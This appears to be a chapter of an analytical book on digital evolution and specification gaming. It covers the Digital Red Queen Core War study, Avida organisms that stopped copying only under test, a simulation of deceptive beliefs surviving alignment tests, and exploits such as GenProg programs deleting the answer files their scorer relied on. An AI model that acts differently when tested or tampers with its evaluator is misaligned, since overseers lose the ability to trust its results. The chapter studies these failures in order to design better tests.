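*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, instead of the random changes in these soups, to supply variation among programs in the game Core War. These programs, called warriors, share a circular memory of 8,000 cells and take turns executing one instruction. A warrior attacks by writing an invalid instruction where an opponent is about to execute. It can also start extra processes, and it stays alive as long as any of its processes is running. Human players have invented warriors that bomb memory blindly, copy themselves to many places, or scan for enemies before striking.

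The procedure starts with one warrior. In the first round, the language model, GPT-4.1 mini, produces candidates to beat it, and the best one becomes that round's champion. Each later champion must do well against the starting warrior and all previous champions. The name comes from the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

Fitness rewards both surviving and eliminating others. In a battle of $N$ warriors over $T$ steps, warrior $i$ receives

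$$\sum_{\tau=1}^{T}\frac{N}{T}\cdot\frac{A_\tau^i}{\sum_j A_\tau^j},$$

where $A_\tau^i$ is 1 if the warrior is alive at step $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. If one of two warriors kills the other halfway through, it gets 0.5 for the shared half and 1 for the half it spends alone, a total of 1.5. The loser gets 0.5.

Within a round, the program sorts candidate warriors into a grid by how many processes they start and how much memory they touch, and keeps the best one in each cell. This preserves unusual warriors that may lead to better ones later, and performance fell when the researchers removed the grid. The language model's prompt contains a manual for the game and the warrior to improve, but not the opponents or the results of earlier battles, so the warriors adapt to their opponents through selection rather than through planning by the model.

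*Digital Red Queen*, a web article by Sakana AI, which ran the project with MIT, emphasizes that warriors cannot execute outside their artificial machine. Tierra has the same kind of barrier, and both depend on the simulator. Kumar and colleagues had to patch their simulator because some model-written warriors made numbers grow astronomically large.

### Did the warriors become more robust?

A single warrior that the model wrote without evolution beat 1.7% of 294 human-written warriors on average. Eight attempts together beat 22.1%, counting a human warrior as beaten if any of the eight beat it. One round of evolution against each human warrior produced warriors that together beat 89.1%. But these were specialists, and each beat or tied only 27.9% of the human warriors on average.

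The gap between 22.1% and 89.1% overstates what evolution contributes, because the evolved collection came from 294 searches of 1,000 iterations each, while the baseline had eight attempts. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares methods given equal budgets of $20 per problem on nine mathematical problems. Showing a language model a random selection of earlier working programs and asking it for more matched or beat an elaborate evolutionary system on six problems. Asking for independent programs and keeping the best did so on four. The paper did not test Core War, and it ran the evolutionary system only once per problem. Still, Digital Red Queen, which Sebastian Risi also worked on, lacks the obvious baseline of as many independent attempts as evolution had.

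Kumar and colleagues ran the full procedure 96 independent times, each starting from a different human warrior. They measured generality, the share of 317 human warriors that a champion beats or ties without having trained against them. Average generality rose over the rounds. One warrior, which they chose as a strong example, beat 80.13% of the 317 and beat or tied 84.54%.

Kumar and colleagues attribute the rise to the changing set of opponents. This is plausible, but later rounds also start from all the earlier champions and so benefit from more total search. The rise appeared even when each champion faced only the previous one, so it doesn't require a long history of opponents. A longer history did reduce rock-paper-scissors cycles (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A) by 77%. Separating the effect of changing opponents from that of more search would require a run with the same total search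 against one fixed opponent, which Kumar and colleagues don't report.

### Convergence in behavior but not in code

The warriors from the 96 runs also grew more alike in behavior, but not in code. Kumar and colleagues describe a warrior's behavior by its 317 scores, one against each human-written warrior, and these scores varied less between runs as the rounds went on. They also used a standard language tool to turn each program's text into a list of numbers, and the variation in these lists between runs stayed about constant. The researchers compare this to birds and bats, which evolved wings separately.

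The convergence in behavior is weak. It shows up only in the statistics of many runs, and according to the fitted curve, full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. "Behavior" here means results in battle, not the methods behind them. If later warriors win most of their battles, their lists of scores will look alike even if one wins by bombing and another by copying itself. Kumar and colleagues show warriors with quite different strategies.

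All 96 runs used the same language model and instructions, so the model's tendencies might have made the results converge. The lack of convergence in code is evidence against this, but it isn't decisive, because comparing program texts can miss similarities in how the programs work. Repeating the runs with other language models would be a better test. *DEI* (2026) builds on the procedure with several different models, but they exchange champions during the runs, so their results aren't independent repetitions.

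### Two checks for a testbed

Suppose agents in a shared world begin to steal from one another, and a researcher suspects that they learn it from each other. The researcher would first run the same agents separately as a baseline, with the same resources and the same number of opportunities to steal, and record when the first theft occurs. If isolated agents start stealing just as soon, contact may explain why theft spreads but not why it begins. This requires a detector for single thefts, because a measure that responds only once theft is common would repeat the mistake made in 2024.

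The second check is to repeat the experiment from independent starts. A single run of the BFF soup had a 60% chance of showing no takeover within 16,000 epochs. With five runs, the chance of seeing none falls to about 8%. Rarer outcomes require many more runs. Takeovers occurred in three out of 1,000 runs when runs lasted 128 epochs, and at that rate a researcher needs about 1,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Repetition alone doesn't identify a cause. The 2024 takeovers occurred in hundreds of runs, but all of those runs included interaction, so repeating them can't establish whether takeovers depend on it.

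## Avida: repeatable evolution, and organisms that behaved differently under test

Tierra showed that self-copying programs can evolve, but it was awkward to experiment with. In 1992, the physicist Chris Adami tried to get its programs to add numbers by giving them extra processor time for correct sums. Some simple tasks evolved, but Adami kept running into Tierra's limitations, Ofria and Wilke write in *Avida*, a guide to the system that came out of this work. He wanted a system he could experiment on the way the microbiologist Richard Lenski experiments on bacteria, he explains in *Digital Evolution*. In 1993, he started building Avida at the California Institute of Technology with Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, it has become the most widely used digital system for studying evolution.

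### Private memory and rewarded tasks

Avida's programs, called organisms, copy themselves one instruction at a time and find places in their code by matching labels, as Tierra's do. Tierra's programs share one memory and can execute each other's code, but each Avida organism has its own memory and searches for labels only there. In the usual setup, organisms cannot read or change each other's genomes, so parasites like Ray's cannot arise, though an experimenter can allow them in the settings. This makes Avida poorer than Tierra in one respect, but it makes behavior easier to explain, because everything an organism does follows from its own code and the numbers it receives.

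The organisms usually live on a grid, one to a cell. When an organism divides, Avida puts the offspring in a nearby cell and kills any organism already there, so the organisms that copy themselves fastest take over the grid. An organism can copy itself faster by using fewer instructions or by earning a faster processor. It earns one by reading numbers from its environment, computing something the experimenter has chosen to reward, and outputting the right answer. The organism gets the faster processor only in its next life cycle, and its offspring gets it too. Ofria and Wilke explain that if the reward came at once, mutants that performed tasks but never divided could take up all the processor time, and reproduction would stop.

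Avida's designers did not foresee that organisms would evolve to guess answers. Avida checks whether an answer is right but not how the organism arrived at it, and guessing often took less time than computing. The numbers were originally 16 bits long, so if all answers are equally likely, a guess is right once in 65,536 tries. The designers switched to 32-bit numbers, which lowers the odds to one in about 4.3 billion.

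### Fifty populations and a hard function

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) used Avida to study a problem that troubled Darwin, which was how an eye could evolve in small steps when it has many parts and seems useless without them. In place of an eye, they used a logic function called EQU ("equals"), which compares two binary numbers and outputs 1 wherever their digits agree and 0 wherever they differ. For example, comparing 1100 with 1010 gives 1001. The numbers in the experiment had 32 digits, and an organism was rewarded only if it got every digit right.

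Avida's language had only one logic instruction, *nand*, which outputs 0 where both inputs have a 1 and 1 everywhere else. Organisms had to build every other logic function from it. Applying *nand* to a number and itself flips every bit, which gives NOT. Applying *nand* to two numbers and flipping every bit of the result gives AND. EQU takes at least five *nand* operations, plus instructions between them to move the numbers around, and the shortest program the researchers could write for it has 19 instructions. The researchers rewarded nine functions, doubling the reward for each additional *nand* operation a function requires.

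| Functions | Fewest *nand* operations | Processor speed multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| NOT, NAND | 1 | 2 |
| AND, OR_N (A or not B) | 2 | 4 |
| OR, AND_N (A and not B) | 3 | 8 |
| NOR (neither), XOR (one but not both) | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 5 | 32 |

An organism could earn each reward once per lifetime, and the rewards multiplied together. An organism that performed all nine functions ran $2^{25}$ (about 34 million) times as fast as one of the same length that performed none.

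Lenski and colleagues ran 50 populations under identical conditions, each with different random numbers, for nearly 16,000 generations. Each population started with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction ancestor. Fifteen of its instructions copied the genome, and the other 35 did nothing. The ancestor performed none of the functions, and no single mutation could give it even the simplest one. Copying introduced 0.225 mutations per birth on average. EQU evolved in 23 of the 50 populations.

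They then ran another 50 populations in which only EQU was rewarded, and it evolved in none. If rewarding the simpler functions made no difference, a gap this large between the two sets of runs would arise by chance about four times in a billion. The new populations failed despite trying more genomes, an average of 21.5 million different ones against 12.2 million in the original runs, because their organisms tended to have smaller genomes and reproduce faster. The results show that rewarding simpler functions made a large difference, but they don't prove that EQU can never evolve without those rewards. A process that succeeded in 5% of runs would still fail 50 times in a row about 8% of the time.

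The researchers tested whether any particular simpler function was necessary by withdrawing the reward for each of the eight in turn, and then for each possible pair. They ran ten populations under each of the resulting 36 sets of conditions. EQU evolved at least once under every set, and in 124 of the 360 populations overall (34%). When all nine functions earned rewards, it evolved in 46% of populations, but chance could explain the difference. So EQU needed some simpler functions to build on, but no single one or pair was indispensable. A researcher could ask the same question about a complicated exploit in a testbed, because blocking one harmless skill that seems to lead to the exploit may achieve little if there are many other routes.

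These percentages depend on the experiment's conditions. Ofria told Discover (2005) that he later repeated the experiment with a limited supply of numbers for the organisms to process. EQU then evolved in every trial, in about a fifth of the time. He suspects this happened because several kinds of organism could now coexist, which gave evolution more chances.

### Finding causes by undoing mutations

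Researchers can use Avida's records to trace any organism back to the original ancestor without gaps. Lenski and colleagues did this for the most common organism at the end of one run, counting a step each time an offspring's genome differed from its parent's. The line of descent had 344 steps, and EQU first appeared at step 111. Of the first 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 had no effect and 18 lowered it. The most surprising step, number 110, destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had the resulting genome, and the next mutation in the line produced EQU.

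The harmful mutation might have been necessary for EQU, or it might have survived only because such a valuable mutation happened to follow it. Even a complete family tree would look the same in both cases. So the researchers took the first organism that performed EQU, reversed only the mutation from step 110, and ran the result. It could no longer perform EQU, which means the harmful mutation was necessary in that genome.

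They repeated the check in all 23 populations that evolved EQU. In five, the mutation just before the one that produced EQU had been harmful. Reversing the harmful mutation destroyed EQU in three of the five and left it intact in the other two, so the family trees alone could not show whether EQU depended on the earlier mutation.

This method shows what a particular genome needed, but not whether the population would have evolved EQU by another route. The 23 successful lines took between 51 and 721 steps to reach EQU. To estimate how much the harmful mutation improved the odds, researchers would have to restart many populations from just before the mutation occurred, half with it and half without.

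Lenski and colleagues also took the first organism to perform EQU and replaced each of its 60 instructions, one at a time, with an instruction that does nothing. Of these instructions, 35 were necessary for EQU, and 22 of those also served simpler functions. This overlap helps explain why the populations that earned nothing for simpler functions failed to evolve EQU, since selection did not favor keeping the pieces from which it could later form.

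Removing instructions one at a time can also mislead. In another population, the first organism to perform EQU seemed to use only 17 instructions for it, two fewer than the best handwritten program. The count was too low because the organism's genome was partly redundant. When two pieces of code back each other up, removing either one alone does no visible harm, so both look unnecessary. The method therefore gives only a minimum for the number of instructions involved, and the same caution applies to any attempt to locate a behavior in a system by disabling one part at a time.

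This worked smoothly because the researchers chose EQU beforehand and could detect it automatically. When Ofria used Avida to study something else, a behavior evolved that he was not looking for.

### The organisms that stopped copying

The study concerned high mutation rates. Ofria and Wilke describe earlier experiments in which a strain that copied itself slowly could beat a faster one if mutations were frequent enough. Most offspring are mutants then, so a genome that still works after a random change has an advantage, even if it copies more slowly. Ofria wanted to study this robustness separately from the gains in speed that organisms make by performing tasks, so he needed mutations to continue while copying rates stayed the same.

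Lehman and colleagues' collection describes an experiment that Ofria ran in Avida. He set the system to pause whenever a mutation occurred and run the mutant in an isolated test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it. Otherwise it stayed in the population. Deleting every faster mutant should have kept copying rates from rising, but after staying constant for a while, they started to climb.

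Ofria found that the test environment gave every organism the same input numbers, while the inputs in the main population varied. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received the test's numbers. The system deleted only mutants that copied too fast, so an organism that didn't copy passed. In the main population, it received other numbers, performed its tasks and reproduced at full speed.

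This could happen without any organism working out that it was in a test. A mutant that performed a newly rewarded task on every input copied itself faster in the test, so the system deleted it. Another mutant might happen to have code that performed the task on most inputs but failed on the numbers used in the test. The system kept that one, and it multiplied. Ofria meant the procedure to stop all improvement, but it stopped only the improvements it could detect, and the rest accumulated.

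The two published accounts differ on what the organisms did during the test. Ofria told Discover in 2005 that they "stopped processing numbers", while Lehman and colleagues write that they appeared not to replicate at all. Either behavior would have passed, but a failure to replicate is easier to notice, because a simple comparison would show that the same organism thrives in the population. An organism that only skips its tasks looks like an ordinary slow one.

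Ofria first changed the test to use random inputs from the same distribution as those in the main population. This helped, but copying rates continued to rise. The organisms now performed their rewarded tasks only some of the time, using the random inputs as a source of chance. For example, a program could perform a task only when the last digit of an input was 1. If a mutant performed a task half the time, it had a 50% chance of skipping that task during the test. The mutants that skipped it passed, and then reproduced faster than their ancestors in the population.

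This second failure had a different cause. The fixed inputs had made the test recognizably different from normal life. Random inputs removed that difference, and the organisms followed the same rule during the test as they did outside it. They passed because a single test is a small sample of what an organism does. As Lehman and colleagues describe the setup, the system also tested an organism only when a mutation occurred, so exact copies of an organism that had passed were not tested.

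Testing each mutant ten times would have caught nearly all the organisms that performed a task half the time, since only one in 1,024 would pass every test. But an organism that performed the task once in a hundred lifetimes would pass all ten tests about 90% of the time. It would also gain much less from the task, so repeated testing limits how much improvement can go undetected but doesn't eliminate it.

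Ofria finally fixed the problem by having the system track copying rates along each line of descent and eliminate, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have reproduced faster than its ancestors. This method did not rely on an isolated test, where an organism could look slower than it was. It was feasible because Avida keeps complete records and a program that briefly copies too fast in a simulated grid does no damage. Where a single action can cause serious harm, tracking what a system does in actual use may detect the problem too late.

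### Hiding without intent

In the three-level scheme of Ecoffet and colleagues, Ofria's ideal objective was a population that did not get faster. His procedure rewarded organisms that were slow in the test and fast everywhere else, and that is what evolved. The selection pressure came from deleting organisms based on their test results. If he had only recorded the results, organisms would have gained nothing by slowing down in the test. So the risk of this kind of selection arises when test results affect which systems survive or have successors.

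The organisms don't meet the strict definition of goal-directedness, although Ofria describes them as having tricked him. An organism that stops copying on certain inputs should also stop if those inputs turn up in the main population, where stopping only puts it at a disadvantage. If we assumed it was trying to avoid detection, we would wrongly expect it to keep copying there, but we could predict its behavior correctly from its code. The later change to performing tasks at random doesn't indicate a plan either, because it came from different organisms spreading after Ofria changed the test, as different parasites did in Tierra when their hosts became resistant.

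As with the cheats in Tierra, researchers can't tell from the behavior alone whether a more capable system intends to deceive. A language model may be able to tell that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and could reason about what follows from passing. Avida's organisms could do neither, so researchers have to study language models themselves to find out whether they intend to deceive.

The story is also weak evidence about how often such behavior evolves. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising anecdotes and chose from 90 submissions, and they don't report how many times Ofria ran the experiment. Cicala and colleagues provide better evidence on frequency because they studied 800 runs of their soup, where some programs stopped early only during tests. They also provide stronger evidence about the cause, since they changed only the suspected cue. The situation improved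 after Ofria switched the inputs from fixed to random numbers, but that switch changed more than one thing about the test.

### A simulation of selection by alignment tests

People choose which AI models to use and build on partly by their test scores, so selection might act on AI models too. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, explores this with a simulation in which each AI model is a collection of "beliefs". Each belief has a numerical *value*, $v$, for how good or bad its effect on the world is, and an *alignment signal*, $a$, for how good it looks on the test. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its value is negative and its alignment signal is positive, which means it is harmful but scores well on the test. Unlike the behavior of Ofria's organisms, a deceptive belief doesn't change when someone tests it.

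Each question in a test activates some of a model's beliefs. The model's fitness $F$ is the average alignment signal of the activated beliefs, weighted by how strongly each is active. The chance that a model becomes a parent of the next generation is proportional to $e^{\beta F}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of selection. At $\beta=15$, a model that scores 0.1 higher than another leaves about 4.5 times as many offspring on average. Value affects reproduction only through its correlation with the alignment signal, $\rho$, which represents how well the test tracks what is actually good.

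In the simplest version, $v$ and $a$ follow normal distributions centered on zero, and the share of beliefs that start out deceptive depends only on $\rho$. Eicher generates the two numbers from independent standard normal variables $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. With both spreads set to one,

$$v=Z_1,\qquad a=\rho Z_1+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,Z_2.$$

If we plot $(Z_1,Z_2)$ as a point on a plane, every direction from the center is equally likely. Let $\varphi=\arcsin\rho$, so that $\rho=\sin\varphi$ and $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}=\cos\varphi$. A point at distance $r$ and angle $\theta$ then has $v=r\cos\theta$ and $a=r\sin(\theta+\varphi)$. The value is negative when $\theta$ lies between $90^\circ$ and $270^\circ$, and the signal is positive when $\theta$ lies between $-\varphi$ and $180^\circ-\varphi$. Both conditions hold between $90^\circ$ and $180^\circ-\varphi$, a slice $90^\circ-\varphi$ wide out of the full $360^\circ$.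 The deceptive share is therefore

$$\frac{90^\circ-\varphi}{360^\circ}=\frac14-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi},$$

with the angle in radians on the right. When the test is unrelated to value ($\rho=0$), a quarter of beliefs are deceptive. At $\rho=0.8$, which would be a very good test by most standards, the share is still about 10%. Since half of all beliefs have a positive signal, this means that about one in five of the beliefs that look good is harmful.

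With $\rho=0$, the deceptive share rose from 25% before selection to an average of 34.7% over 50 runs. Selection removes beliefs with a bad signal, whether or not they are harmful, so beliefs with a good signal, including deceptive ones, make up more of what is left. If selection removed every belief with a negative signal and did nothing else, the deceptive share would double to 50%. It stayed well below that because this version has no mutation and models pass on their beliefs as a fixed bundle, so selection can only pick the best of the bundles that existed at the start.

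Eicher attributes change in the versions without mutation mainly to drift, meaning chance differences in which models reproduce. Drift can explain why individual runs differ, but it has no consistent direction, so it would leave the average near 25%. The increase in the average must come from selection for the alignment signal.

### From 10% to 32%

In one version, Eicher drew beliefs from three clusters. Benign beliefs averaged 0.7 for both value and signal, neutral ones averaged 0.1 for value and 0.2 for signal, and deceptive ones averaged −0.7 for value and 0.7 for signal. Deceptive beliefs made up 31.8% of the beliefs in the final population when 10% of beliefs came from the deceptive cluster, and 55.3% when half did.

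The 10% and 32% figures can't be compared directly because they measure different things. The 10% is the share of beliefs that come from the deceptive cluster, while the 32% is the share of beliefs from any cluster that have negative value and positive signal. The neutral cluster must contain many of these, because its averages are so close to zero. If value and signal vary independently within each cluster, with a standard deviation between 0.3 and 1, then roughly a quarter of all beliefs are deceptive at the start. Selection would have raised that share to about a third, much as it did in the simple version with $\rho=0$. This is still a change for the worse, but much smaller than a tripling.

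Mutation, which replaces some inherited beliefs with random ones from the full set, gave selection more variation to act on. Under strong selection ($\beta=15$), the average test score reached 0.96, compared with 0.70 without mutation. But the models' actual value fell slightly, from −0.058 under weak selection to −0.083 under strong selection, so the test scores alone would have been misleading.

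Eicher then changed the tests and compared each version with an unchanged baseline. Replacing questions over time to target deceptive beliefs that had become common did not help on its own, and the models' average value fell. Gradually improving the evaluator, by raising the correlation between signal and value, lowered the deceptive share by 4.4 percentage points but also lowered test scores. Eicher counts the lower scores as a drawback because developers have a commercial interest in high-scoring models. Combining both changes with mutation gave the best result. The deceptive share fell by 8.7 points, value rose, and test scores stayed about the same.

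Eicher concludes that the measures work together and that none is enough alone, but the comparison doesn't establish this because it doesn't test any pair of measures. An improving evaluator plus mutation might do just as well with the questions left unchanged. Testing this would require removing one measure at a time from the successful combination, as Lenski and colleagues did with rewards and instructions. Eicher names such tests as a next step.

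The simulation's assumptions limit how far these numbers apply to real AI systems. Beliefs in it are separate items whose effects simply add up, every model has the same number of them, and Eicher chose their distribution. "Reproduction" stands for several things, including training a new model from an old one, reusing data and attracting more users, which probably don't all depend on test scores to the same degree. The correlation $\rho$ affects the outcome more than anything else, and it is an input that Eicher varies, not an estimate from alignment tests. So we can't use the simulation to estimate what share of a real model's harmful tendencies would survive testing. The more general point, that stronger selection on an imperfect test can raise scores without making the models any better, does carry over, since it doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

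The simulation may also be too optimistic, because its beliefs cannot change in response to the test. Eicher proposes a further version in which models choose beliefs to maximize their alignment signal, which would be closer to what happened in Avida. There, selection produced organisms whose test results predicted their behavior less well than their ancestors' results had, so $\rho$ itself would have fallen.

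## Evolved creatures and programs that exploited their scoring

The story of Ofria's organisms, which stopped copying themselves during a test, is one of 32 anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues chose from 90 submissions for *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*. The researchers behind each chosen story became coauthors. The stories fall into four categories: fitness functions that rewarded the wrong thing, evolved solutions that relied on unknown bugs in software or hardware, legitimate solutions that went beyond what the experimenters expected, and results that resemble biology, such as Tierra's parasites.

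Someone building a testbed also needs to know what to repair, which these categories don't fully identify. The right repair depends on what made the specification gaming possible. The score may measure the wrong thing, the simulator may calculate its world incorrectly, or a candidate may be able to interfere with the scoring.

### Scores that measured the wrong thing

In 1994, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks, together with the small neural networks that turned their joints. For movement on land, he scored each creature by its average speed over ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for legs or snake-like wriggling, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fall over. Some added a somersault to travel farther.

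Falling over scored well because a taller body moves farther when it falls. If a rigid tower 10 meters tall topples sideways, its center moves about 5 meters, an average speed of half a meter per second over a 10-second trial. Doubling the height doubles the speed. Mutation can make a body taller much more easily than it can produce a coordinated gait.

The physics was correct, since real towers fall too, but the score wrongly counted movement that came from the creature's starting height. Sims therefore gave each creature time to collapse and settle before measuring its speed.

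Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump, and his first fix to the scoring failed. He began by scoring each creature on the greatest height its center of gravity reached. This mostly produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally a tall tower scored well without moving. So he switched to the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, which gave a motionless tower nothing. But some very tall creatures then scored nearly ten times better than the earlier jumpers. They had a few large blocks for a head on top of a long thin pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and toppled headfirst, which swung the foot high into the air.

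The mistake is easy to see when the score is written out. Let $h_b(t)$ be the height of block $b$ at time $t$, and let $f$ be the block that starts lowest. Krcah's second score was

$$\max_t h_f(t), \qquad\text{while jumping is closer to}\qquad \max_t \min_b h_b(t),$$

the greatest height reached by the creature's lowest part at that moment. The two agree for a creature that stays upright. They separate when it turns over, because its head is then near the ground while its foot is in the air.

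Tests of software can have the same weakness. GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs, and its fitness function is the number of tests a program passes. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a faulty sorting program and tested whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which has no numbers out of order. The test should also have checked that the output contained the same numbers as the input. In another project, the fitness function limited how much processor time a program could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping uses none. The researchers had written the tests with human programmers in mind, who would be unlikely to submit either kind of program.

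### Free energy from faulty physics

Sims's swimming creatures scored well for a different reason. His simulator originally used the Euler method, which calculates the forces at the start of each time step and treats them as constant until the next one. The error is small for slow movements and grows quickly for fast ones. For a part that vibrates like a weight on a spring, with angular frequency $\omega$ and time step $\Delta t$, every step multiplies the energy by

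$$1+(\omega\,\Delta t)^2,$$

although the true energy stays constant. If $\omega\,\Delta t$ is 0.01, the energy grows by 1% over 100 steps. If the part vibrates ten times as fast, the energy grows 2.7-fold. Sims's swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts rapidly, and the energy this created drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. His jumpers benefited from another bug. When the corners of two of their own body parts touched in a certain way, the simulator threw them into the air.

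Nick Cheney and colleagues met a similar problem when they evolved soft robots made of many small cells. To save computation, their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, on the assumption that small bodies are more stable. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. The time steps were then so long that a robot's lowest cells could sink into the ground before the simulator detected the collision. The simulator then pushed them back out with a strong upward force, so the robots vibrated and drifted quickly across the ground. The researchers increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator chose its time step.

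In 1997, Robert Feldt tried to evolve software that brakes an aircraft as it lands on a carrier, by controlling the pressure on two drums attached to a cable. He expected this to take many generations, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. The evolved programs were creating forces too large for the computer to store, so the recorded values rolled over to zero, like an old car's odometer. These programs got perfect scores because the scoring rewarded low stress on the aircraft and pilot.

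In these cases the simulator needed fixing, not the score, because speed through water and low stress on a pilot are sensible things to measure. Researchers can often tell whether the simulator or the score is at fault by rerunning the winning candidate with a shorter time step or in another simulator. The twitching swimmers and the vibrating robots would then lose most of their speed, while Sims's towers would still fall.

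Experimenting with real objects avoids errors in simulated physics, but it also introduces influences that the experimenters did not anticipate. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, retells an experiment in which Bird and Layzell evolved real electronic circuits. They wanted an oscillator, which produces a steady rhythm, and they left out capacitors, the parts that usually set the timing. One circuit earned a near-perfect score, yet an oscilloscope showed that its output fluctuated. The circuit was working as a radio, with the tracks on its circuit board acting as an antenna that picked up signals from computers in the laboratory. Some of those signals looked steady during the two milliseconds sampled for scoring.

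### Scorers within reach of the programs

In another GenProg experiment, the fitness function compared each program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the files when it ran. The test counted a missing file as a perfect match, so the other programs in the population got perfect scores as well.

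Closeness to the correct output was a good measure, and there was no simulated world that could contain errors. The fix here is to prevent candidates from writing to anything that the scorer treats as the truth or that affects other candidates' scores, and to count a missing file as a failure.

*Evo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which one language model improves the software around another, is a practical example of such separation. The first model may read the expected answers and earlier scores, because it needs them to diagnose failures, but it can write only to the software it is improving and to its own workspace. The scoring code and the count of attempts are kept separately on the host system. The model could still misuse what it can read, so the benchmark has further controls against copying answers from the web.

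### Why repairs often moved the exploit

After Krcah changed the scoring to rule out the tower, the creatures evolved the somersault. William Punch had a similar experience when he worked with physicists to evolve low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point, which the physicists' energy model failed to rule out. They corrected the model, but the next results broke a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

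Fixing a flaw in the scoring removes one way to score well, but selection still favors the highest scores that mutation can reach. Whether evolution next produces another exploit or the intended behavior depends mostly on which is easier to find. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici, for example, expected their light-seeking robots to steer smoothly toward a lamp, but many evolved to spin their way there, which was a legitimate solution. A very large share of the possible genomes produce spinning, while smooth steering needs a delicate balance between the two wheels. If exploits are as common among the possible genomes as spinning was, blocking one achieves little.

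There is also a mathematical reason to expect more exploits. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of specification gaming by coding agents, cites a 2022 proof by Skalse and colleagues that almost every stand-in for a true objective can be gamed. The proof doesn't establish how hard the remaining exploits are to find, which is what matters in practice. After Sims corrected his simulator, his creatures evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics. GenProg's users also eventually got working programs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain actions.

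Fixing one exploit can leave its underlying cause in place. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes programs that decide what a language model should keep in its limited working memory. The evaluator did not check that each program's list of items to keep had the permitted length, and an evolved program exploited this. The researchers added the check. They also report a second exploit that worked differently but also relied on an output requirement the evaluator did not enforce. They discarded the final program of that run and reported an earlier one. Listing and enforcing every requirement on a valid output would have been a broader repair than adding only the length check.

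Lehman and colleagues advise experimenters to watch their evolved solutions regularly. Watching exposed Krcah's somersaults because the creatures' survival did not depend on how they looked to him. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which human judgments served as the reward. People watched video clips of a simulated robot hand and judged which clips came closer to grasping an object. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold the object. The researchers then added visual cues that made depth easier to judge. A check that plays no part in selection is therefore worth keeping, even if it is only a person looking at the winners.

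### Hide-and-seek

The creatures and programs described so far did not learn during their lives. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), a paper from OpenAI, reports similar exploits among agents that did. The agents were trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a neural network by trial and error so that it earns more reward. Two teams played hide-and-seek in a simulated physical world with boxes, ramps and walls. At each step, the hiders received +1 if the seekers could see none of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and neither team received a reward, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents got no reward for touching the objects.

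In early versions, the world had no edge. The hiders learned to grab a wall and run away behind it forever, as Dharna and colleagues recount. The OpenAI researchers enclosed the play area and added a penalty for going too far outside it, after which a longer contest developed:

| Approximate number of games | New strategy |
|---|---|
| 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock the boxes in place |
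| 100 million | Seekers climb into the shelters with ramps |
| 110 million | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them |
| 380 million | Seekers "surf" to the shelters on top of boxes |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build |

The researchers had expected the contest to end when the hiders locked the ramps, but the seekers brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed onto the box and rode it to the shelter. This surfing works because an agent can push itself along even when it isn't standing on the ground, and a box it stands on and holds moves with it. OpenAI admits that it did not know its environment supported some of the strategies.

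Baker and colleagues count surfing as one of the contest's six stages, which begin with simple running and chasing, and also list it among the design inaccuracies that agents exploited. Both descriptions are fair, since the seekers were pursuing the reward they were given, in a way that would be impossible in a real room. The physics stayed the same, and the hiders limited the damage by locking the boxes, though teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock them all. Rivals also have no reason to remove an exploit that helps their own side. The hiders, for example, pushed ramps into a corner at an angle that sent the ramps through the wall and out of the game.

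If a weak search finds no exploit, that is poor evidence that a stronger one won't. Anyone who had stopped after 200 million games would have concluded that the world contained no such loophole. Smaller training setups, which learned from 8,000 or 16,000 pieces of experience at a time instead of 64,000, never got as far as locking the ramps. Similarly, Martin Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent in the computer game *NetHack* to find the Oracle, a character deep in a dungeon, and were surprised when it succeeded 40% of the time. The agent stayed on the first level and ate a mold that causes hallucinations, which make monsters change appearance at random. Sooner or later one of them looked like the Oracle, and the game's reward check counted it as the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had trained in the same environment without finding this exploit.

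The hide-and-seek agents come closer to strict goal-directedness than anything in Tierra or Avida. Rooms, boxes and team sizes varied from game to game, and we can predict a trained hider's behavior across these layouts by assuming it will do what keeps its team out of sight. When Baker and colleagues reduced the variation, fewer stages emerged. But the hiders' skill generalized only partly. When the researchers retrained the agents on five new tasks with the same kinds of objects, the agents learned faster and finished with higher rewards than networks trained from scratch on three of them. They learned slightly more slowly than those networks on building a shelter around a cylinder, even though this resembles what hiders do in every game.

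### The Darwin Gödel Machine

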